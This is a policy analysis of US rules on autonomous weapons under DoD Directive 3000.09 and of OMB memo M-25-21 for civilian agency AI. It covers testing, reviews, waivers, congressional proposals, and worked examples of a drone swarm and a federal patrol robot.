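The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate".

The omission is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. That judgment can cover how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander may exercise it hours before the weapon fires.

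The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Its controls have to show trained operators what the weapon is doing, which actions they perform and which the weapon performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003, apparently without realising that they would fire, needed that kind of information.

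Testers can check most of these things, for example by putting operators in front of a screen and finding out whether the operators know what the weapon will do next. But testers cannot measure whether the level of human judgment is appropriate, so the officials who review the weapon decide that.

### Testing, and testing again

Every weapon covered by the directive must undergo realistic developmental and operational tests, whatever purchasing route the service uses. The tests must account for an enemy who adapts and include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions nobody designed the weapon to take. The weapon must also meet MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that applies to the Navy's boats.

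The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", a term that covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. It calls for reducing the risk of failures to an acceptable level that still lets the weapon do its job, rather than to the lowest possible level, which would mean never firing.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or reliability, but it makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for both. Without a number, nobody can say how much testing is enough. If the limit were one unintended engagement in a thousand trials, showing that a weapon met it with 95 percent confidence would take 2,995 trials without a failure, and few weapons will ever get that many realistic trials.

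After the first operational test, any further change to the weapon must go through tests to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes these changes in terms of operating states, such as standby, searching and attacking. A table called the state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. A weapon with n states has

n(n − 1)

possible moves from one state to a different one. With six states there are 30, and a seventh state adds 12 more. Testers must examine each new state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

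This works well for conventional software but less well for a learned component, because retraining can change *when* a weapon switches from searching to attacking without adding a state or a permitted move. The matrix would look the same even if the weapon had begun to misclassify buses as missile launchers. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the retraining would not meet the clearest trigger for a full retest.

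The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software using new data. This is valuable in war, when an enemy may find a new way to fool the weapon. But each change needs testing, so a service must be able to retest its weapons as often as it reprograms them.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development begins and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

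In the first review, the officials mostly check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that plans for realistic testing are in place. By the second review, the services must have demonstrated the weapon, its controls and its training, and set up monitoring to catch later changes in how and where people use it. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

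A weapon that a company developed with its own money seems to need only the second review, because the department never takes it through formal development. This matters now that the services want to buy nearly finished designs. Trials don't count as operational use, so a service can also experiment with a prototype before the second review.

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so "substantially" that they fall outside what the officials approved. The directive does not specify how much retraining makes a neural network's algorithm substantially different.

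Four kinds of use need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones by firing at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

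The second exemption is understandable because an incoming missile leaves little time to consult anyone. It would also let a new system that works like Patriot's automatic mode skip the senior review if it were guarding an air base. A system built for that kind of defence killed the three airmen in 2003. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the testing rules would still apply, and the weapon's safety would depend heavily on them.

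The third exemption extends the same treatment to uncrewed machines. Saving a person's life may justify some risk of a mistaken launch, but saving a drone usually doesn't, because a commander can replace it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice covers the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It has a 30-day deadline and can include a classified annex.

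The public cannot tell how strictly officials apply these requirements. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon had said little about which weapons had gone through the reviews or what the results were. Congress has since required a yearly report to its defence committees on approvals and deployments through 2029. Under the directive, an offensive, fully autonomous weapon would need approval or a waiver. Just Security reads the directive as showing that the military does not currently authorise such weapons, but the directive does not establish that, and the Congressional Research Service notes that officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing any.

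### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security tests the definitions by considering whether a swarm of drones may hunt down enemy tanks one at a time after their formation has scattered. In its example, aerial reconnaissance finds the formation, and a brigade launches the swarm 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have dispersed to find cover.

At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review because a person selected the target group. The directive's examples of a specific target group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks".

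After the tanks scatter, whether the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon should depend on whether the drones have kept track of the tanks the commander selected. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the commander chose the formation, the swarm is still attacking selected targets. If the swarm has lost them and starts looking for anything shaped like a tank, it is choosing targets by type. Under the directive, a particular model of tank is not a specific target group, so on the most natural reading the swarm has then become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight.

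A reasonable counterargument is that a swarm could be treated as a homing missile with a wider field of view. The directive counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch. Operators rely on tactics to maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The directive therefore already allows some chance of a wrong target.

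How much wider is the difficulty. Suppose the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres per hour in any direction. Five minutes after the sighting, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, when the brigade launches the swarm, the circle covers about 314, and it keeps growing during the flight. Suppose also that the area contains one other vehicle per 50 square kilometres that the drones can't distinguish from the tanks. If N is the number of tanks in the formation, A the area and ρ the density of other vehicles, the expected number of wrong vehicles is ρA, and their share of everything the drones might attack is roughly

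ρA / (N + ρA)

With ten tanks, that share is about 4 percent after five minutes and 39 percent after twenty. The density is invented, but the area grows with the square of the delay at any density. The directive sets no limit on this share for missiles or swarms.

The directive's rule on time and area gives better guidance. If the drones can't complete the attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or ask an operator. With a working radio link, they can send back pictures and let the operator choose again. If the enemy is jamming the link, they must give up the attack. An army that wants them to keep searching despite the jamming wants an autonomous weapon. That weapon would need both senior reviews, because none of the exemptions covers an attack on a tank column.

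The commander could instead confine the search to a marked area. According to Just Security, it is doubtful that a boundary alone preserves the original human judgment, and unclear how far the commander would be responsible if the drones then attacked unlawfully. A large area would not be enough, but a small one with a short time limit is a much better safeguard because the swarm could find fewer other vehicles.

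### Arguments over the standard

Journalists and researchers often explain the policy with the phrase "human in the loop", which the directive never uses. US officials place the important decision before the weapon fires, when a commander who understands it authorises its use in a particular place, for a limited time and against a known kind of target. "Human in the loop" suggests instead that safety comes from a person at the controls at the moment of firing. Just Security adds that people use "loop" terms, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, and that these terms mix technical ability with military policy.

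Patriot's record supports part of the official view, because a soldier approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. A commander with an hour to study the airspace might have exercised more judgment than an operator with a minute.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, considers the standard too weak. It wants meaningful human control over the selection of targets and the use of force, whereas "judgment" exercised in advance may leave nobody in control when the weapon kills someone. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban before such weapons spread. The US government opposes a ban, arguing that automated targeting can be more accurate and do less harm to civilians.

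Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument in cases like the scattered tanks. A commander's judgment when authorising a weapon is only as good as their ability to predict what it will encounter. That may be enough for a missile that reaches an isolated warship in two minutes, but the case is much weaker for a swarm that searches a populated valley for an hour. A vague standard can cover both cases, but it also lets the department decide for itself whether it has complied.

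In February 2026 a similar disagreement broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that the law and its own policies should set the limits, not a supplier's terms of use.

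Anthropic's argument concerned reliability, which the directive's tests are supposed to establish. The Pentagon could fairly object that a supplier does not know the details of a mission and that nobody elected it to make weapons policy. But the department's policy is a weaker limit than a law, because the department can rewrite it and the deputy secretary can waive its reviews. Testers also need the supplier's knowledge of how its model fails, and they are less likely to get it if the department and the supplier are in a legal or political fight.

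### The revision ordered in June

Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the presidential memorandum told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. That was its main aim, but it also ordered that Directive 3000.09 be reviewed and updated within 90 days.

That deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. An unpublished revision could still exist. The law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but telling the committees does not make the change public.

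Just Security recommended a modest update to the directive. The Pentagon would specify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, which would help with the scattered tanks. The directive would also address AI "agents" that plan operations and recommend actions to commanders, because the policy currently excludes systems that are not part of a weapon. If such an agent proposed 100 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each, the officer would have 36 seconds per target. Every weapon used could count as semi-autonomous even though the officer selecting the targets had no more time to think than a Patriot crew.

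### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail about what a weapon must allow people to do. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

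| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Intervention | Clear ways to switch functions on and off; a way to end an attack only if the weapon is operator-supervised | Human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control |
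| Records | Technology and data sources that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures in service | Data collection and monitoring for each weapon | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of autonomy or AI in a decision to launch or detonate |
| Who can change it | The department | Congress |

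The committee accepted a text that largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's stated aim was to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions.

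The incident repository may be the most useful addition. Near misses can be early signs of an accident, as the console lockups were before the Nogales crash. A count of near misses across all the services would give testers evidence that no single programme can collect. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, and they are less likely to do so if a report could get a programme cancelled.

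Records of a weapon's "logic" will be harder to keep. Engineers can store the picture a neural network received, the label it produced and its confidence, but they generally can't record why it produced that label in a form an investigator could check. The stored pictures would still be very helpful, because investigators could run them through the network again to see whether the mistake recurred.

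Read strictly, the requirement for supervision and intervention would make every autonomous weapon an operator-supervised one, and an operator can't intervene when the enemy has jammed the link. A weapon could meet the requirement by stopping whenever it lost contact, but militaries want autonomy largely so that weapons can keep working without contact. Congress has asked for that ability in the Navy's drone boats. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an armed boat that has lost its link may still fire or may only navigate.

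### What is in the December bill

The defence bill's text of 8 December keeps the House's drone-boat requirement. The bill's research and testing title, as set out by the U.S. House of Representatives, also has sections on a repository and regional hubs for testing, an alternative testing route for selected programmes, and test corridors for small drones. Judging by its name, the repository is for test and evaluation, unlike the Senate committee's register of failures in service.

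None of the sections in that title is about human judgment, intervention or near misses. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate framework elsewhere, because Congress has put its rules on the directive in different parts of past bills. The duty to report changes was in Section 251 of the law for fiscal 2024, in the same research title, but the duties to report deployments and waivers were in Sections 1066 and 1061 of the next two laws, respectively. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons and Reed bill, would amend the permanent body of military law, and such changes can appear in almost any title.

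It is therefore unconfirmed whether the bill still contains the framework. The autonomy measures clearly in the bill are narrower. They include the drone-boat rule, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and a plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance formations and autonomous capabilities. If the framework was dropped, the human-judgment standard remains a policy that the department can change during the revision the president ordered, and Congress would learn of the change afterwards.

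### A new command and a smaller test office

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets the schedule. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October.

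A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The memo's writers say that if legislation does not arrive, the secretary can delegate existing powers instead. The Senate committee had already proposed a robotics command of its own in June, so the idea has support in both places. Money is less certain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up funds were to come from a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt. The defence bill does not obviously fill the gap, since it leaves out $350 billion in mandatory spending that the White House wanted, according to Carter (2026), in *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*

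A single command could improve safety by giving the services common training and rules for armed drones, and by collecting reports of failures that now stay inside separate programmes. But its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". A headquarters that develops weapons, sends them to war and judges whether they are ready would need a strong outside tester, because it would have the same conflict of interest that CBP had when it vouched for its own Predators.

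The outside tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is getting weaker. The office oversees realistic trials for the whole department. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. In the same year, the Senate committee proposed making the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. Congress can still restore the money. The December bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, but this would not make up for a loss of staff to watch tests and analyse the results.

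The services have to test their own weapons, but the directive relies on this office to set the standards for realistic trials, approve test plans for the largest programmes, and decide what data the services must collect after the first operational test. The office also directs how they test a weapon's new operating states. If it doesn't have the staff to follow an update, it may never order the extra test. Twenty weapons, each updated once a week, would produce more than a thousand changes a year, and someone would have to judge whether each change was large enough to test.

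## The White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not apply to an unarmed robot that patrols a federal office building. If the robot uses AI, it comes under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The current memorandum, M-25-21, is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under both, agencies must follow minimum practices for their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses.

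### Which robots count as high-impact

OMB memorandum M-25-21 calls an AI use "high-impact" when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect areas such as human health and safety, critical infrastructure, civil rights or access to government services.

OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. The entry on robots covers "physical movements of robots, robotic appendages, vehicles or craft", as well as industrial equipment, if they have "the potential to cause significant injury to humans". Another entry covers the safety-critical functions of government facilities, emergency services and critical infrastructure, and a third covers the security of government facilities.

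A patrol robot falls under the security entry regardless of its size. A robot that only mops the same floors is presumed high-impact only if it could seriously injure someone, and the agency decides whether it could. If the agency decides it could not, the presumption does not apply and nobody has to justify an exception.

The memo does not cover some dangerous machines. Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so a heavy robot with conventional software can be exempt from the practices while a lighter one with a neural network must follow them. The Predator that crashed near Nogales would probably have been exempt too, since a pilot flew it and its emergency program followed a preset route. The memo also applies only to functions that use or depend on AI, so it would cover a patrol robot's steering but not its battery, even though the battery might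 catch fire.

### What changed from the 2024 memo

The 2024 memo had separate categories for AI that affected safety and AI that affected rights. M-25-21 merged them and made several changes that matter for robots.

| Subject | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Robots presumed to need the practices | Robots in workplaces, schools, housing, transport, medicine or law enforcement | Robots anywhere that could significantly injure someone |
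| Vehicles presumed to need them | Self-moving or partly self-moving vehicles, including in space | Vehicles that could significantly injure someone; no mention of space |
| Exceptions to the presumption | Only the agency's chief AI officer could make one, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate" official makes one and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Impact assessment | Covered ways the AI and the wider system could fail | Names privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not physical failures |
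| Review in service | At least yearly, with new real-world tests | Periodic |
| Fail-safe | Necessary if a person could not step in at once | Necessary "when practicable" |
| Appeals and public feedback | Only for AI affecting rights | For all high-impact AI, where appropriate |

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a history of the two documents, Friedler and Selbst (2025) emphasise how much the new memo kept, including the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the duty to stop non-compliant uses. The main changes they identify are less attention to bias and equity, and the loss of individual rights to notice and to opt out. The new memo is about a third shorter, and they find it hard to tell whether some cuts were meant to change policy or just to save words.

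Two of the cuts look important for robots, whatever the intention. The 2024 impact assessment came closest in these rules to the Pentagon's hazard analysis, because it made agencies consider how a system could fail. The 2024 memo also required agencies to provide a fail-safe when they could not rely on a person to intervene. M-25-21 lets an agency go without one if it considers one impracticable, even though robots that nobody can stop in time need a fail-safe most.

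Dropping "in space" is easier to defend, because a Mars rover has no people nearby to injure. The rover might still count as high-impact, since the definition includes high-value property.

### The practices applied to a patrol robot

Suppose a 180-kilogram wheeled robot patrols a federal building's corridors at night and the lobby by day, at up to 1.5 metres per second. A neural network detects people in the camera images, steers the robot around them, and alerts the guards to anyone who seems out of place.

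*Testing before deployment.* The agency must test the robot and plan how to reduce its risks. If the manufacturer will not share its software or data, the agency can still run the robot and record what it does. Useful trials would put dummies in the robot's path, including one in a wheelchair and one crouching to tie a shoe, with wet floors and low sun through the glass doors. OMB sets no pass mark, so ten trials without a failure could satisfy the memo, although an agency would need 299 to claim 99 percent reliability.

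The agency writes an impact assessment that compares the robot's costs and benefits with those of guards walking the same rounds. The assessment also covers the quality of the data used to develop the network and the effect on the privacy of people the cameras record. The agency must schedule reassessments and also reassess after any "significant modification", which could include retraining the detector or moving the robot from empty corridors into a crowded lobby. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

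Once the robot is in service, the agency has to monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system or its surroundings. The simplest way is to log every emergency stop, collision and human takeover. If emergency stops rise from one every 40 hours to one every 10 hours after the building installs glass partitions, the agency should find out why before someone gets hurt.

Guards need regular training on this particular robot to interpret its alerts and know when to override it. The 2024 memo specifically mentioned automation bias, the problem that affected the Patriot crews. M-25-21 does not mention it, but a sensible course would still cover it, for example by having guards practise on wrong alerts and on intruders the robot has missed.

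*Human oversight and a fail-safe.* OMB accepts that a person cannot always approve a safety action that has to happen immediately. Braking is a good example. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.6 metres

to stop from full speed. An appropriate fail-safe would be a laser scanner, separate from the neural network, that brakes the robot whenever anything is within that distance ahead. The agency also has to think about where the robot stops, because 180 kilograms of machinery in front of a fire exit is a new hazard.

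*Appeals.* A visitor turned away by guards because of the robot's alert should be able to get a prompt review by a person. Appeals make sense for decisions about people but do little for physical safety, because they can't reverse an injury.

*Public feedback.* Where appropriate, the agency must give users and the public a way to comment, and must use their feedback. A phone number on the robot would be enough to start with. Cleaners and wheelchair users may notice long before the guards do that the robot turns corners too tightly.

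Friedler and Selbst's history helps explain why some of these practices fit robots poorly. They trace the memos to a decade of work on civil-rights harms from data and algorithms, which led to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. Some of the 2024 memo's wording came directly from the *Blueprint*. The central concern was that a computer might wrongly deny someone a benefit or mark them as a criminal suspect, so the drafters paid less attention to matters such as stopping distances.

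### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow.

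Small, short pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow those practices where practicable. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI should be able to choose whether to take part. That choice is easier to offer with a chatbot, which an employee can decline to use, than with a patrol robot, which a visitor crossing the lobby cannot easily avoid. The Pentagon's safety standard is stricter on pilots because its rules on accepting risk also cover tests.

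Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. For the patrol robot, that could mean returning to guards on foot or steering the robot by remote control with the network switched off. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant function.

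The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which broadly means a system for intelligence, military command or weapons. For such systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices altogether. The Department of Defense must follow those practices for AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to list each AI use individually. A patrol robot in an ordinary Pentagon office could therefore need the same tests as one at the Department of Labor without appearing in any public inventory.

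### What the inventories reveal about robots

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12 percent of them, or roughly 430, are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Department of Veterans Affairs has most of these, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy.

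Robots are hard to find among the reported uses. The most common categories are science, administration, information technology, law enforcement and health, and agencies left the category blank for many uses. The high-impact uses that news reports describe are software, such as tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and an app that identifies people from photographs. NASA, which operates the Mars rovers, reported 425 uses, only one of them high-impact. It told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research, and that three uses had looked potentially high-impact but did not meet the definition after assessment.

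Some robots could go unlisted under the reporting rules. Agencies can generally leave out research that is not meant to produce a tool for their own use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets them certify many off-the-shelf products on a form instead of listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. If an agency decided that a cleaning robot it had bought could not seriously hurt anyone, that decision could exempt the robot from both the minimum practices and individual listing. Police robots may be even less visible. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) withheld some details from the department's 2024 list because they were sensitive for law enforcement.

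The April deadline showed more about compliance than about robots. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes replies from agencies and their updated inventories:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them.
- Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the standards.
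- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and the independent review had not taken place.
- The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements.
- Homeland Security, which runs the border drones, had not posted an update. Neither had Justice or Transportation.

The duty to stop therefore had some effect, but agencies did not apply it consistently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal office buildings, did not sort the uses in its inventory by risk. GSA would be a natural buyer of patrol robots, but the public could not have learned from the inventory how it had classified one.

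Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found only one in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although it did not need to because it had not classed the tool as high-impact. Under the 2024 rules, agencies relied more on extra time. OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), a blog post by the auditing firm BABL AI. Agencies said they were struggling with independent evaluations and impact assessments, among other things. M-25-21 offers no such extension, so an agency that falls behind has more reason to decide that a use is not high-impact.

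### Testing what an agency buys

An agency that wants to test a robot thoroughly may not know how. In its April 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO found that officials at all five agencies it studied had trouble choosing methods for testing AI, both before and after signing a contract. All five also struggled to get access to experts such as data scientists. NIST officials told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

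A patrol robot is easier to test than most. NIST's courses for response robots measure driving and manoeuvring, and an agency can rehearse in the building where it will use the robot. The courses are much less useful for testing whether the robot's neural network will recognise someone crouching on the floor.

An agency's contract may also leave it unable to require more testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy AI that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new one would have taken too long. It then could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. If GSA bought a patrol robot in the same way, it might have no right to make the manufacturer test a retrained detector, even though GSA would still have to comply with OMB's rules.

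Vendors can also add AI that an agency didn't request. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot. A chatbot poses little physical risk, but a manufacturer could also replace a patrol robot's rule-based navigation with a neural network in a routine update. The memo would then apply to the robot immediately, even though there would be no test results for the new software.

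OMB's companion guidance on purchasing deals with some of this. According to GAO, it calls for testing before a contract is awarded and regular evaluation afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble real conditions as closely as possible. These rules would have helped in the disaster-planning case.

### Who should judge

Under M-25-21, the agency that wants to use a robot decides whether it is high-impact, chooses the tests, appoints the reviewer and accepts the risk. CBP's record with its drones in 2006 shows how badly this arrangement can fail when an agency lacks independent engineers.

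Friedler and Selbst explain why OMB nevertheless leaves so much to agencies. OMB has a single technical office, which could not supervise thousands of uses. Its staff are unlikely to know enough about medicine, policing or wildlife to judge them all, while the agencies employ people who do. OMB therefore requires steps it can check without knowing the subject, such as completing an assessment, and does not set results that a system must achieve. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo and so has a stake in its reputation, but the practical argument is sound, because OMB does not know, as a building's security staff do, when the lobby is crowded and which exits must stay clear.

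That knowledge is most useful for designing tests. It is a weaker reason to let agencies decide whether the rules apply to them, because an agency avoids a great deal of work by deciding that they don't. In the 2025 inventory, agencies decided that 110 uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact were not. If about 430 uses are high-impact, agencies excluded at least a fifth of the presumed high-impact uses they identified. FedScoop found in 2025 that some agencies had much more elaborate plans than others for making these decisions.

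Some exclusions seem reasonable. Around the deadline, for example, the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft office assistants, which mostly draft text and answer questions, as not high-impact. More worryingly, many agencies justified exclusions by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, because that is much easier to determine.

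The Tornado shootdown supports this criticism, because an official could have argued that the computer's label was only one input to the Patriot crew's decision. An agency could make the same argument about a patrol robot that sends alerts to a guard. OMB states that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, but this does not settle how much the person must know independently of the AI before its output stops being a principal basis for the decision.

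Canadian agencies fill in a questionnaire about each system, including how reversible its decisions are, and the answers produce a risk score. Systems with higher scores face stricter requirements and need more senior approval, and the riskiest need approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. Agencies also publish the assessments. Friedler and Selbst point out that an agency can lower its score with safeguards that do not address the main risk, whereas OMB's practices are all compulsory. They don't say which system is better. For a robot that can injure people, the best arrangement would combine OMB's compulsory practices with Canada's outside approval for the riskiest systems.

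OMB could review 110 exclusions in a year, or about two a week, though it could not review 3,611 uses in any depth. Reviewers could spot most doubtful exclusions for patrol robots from the robots' weight, top speed and trial records.
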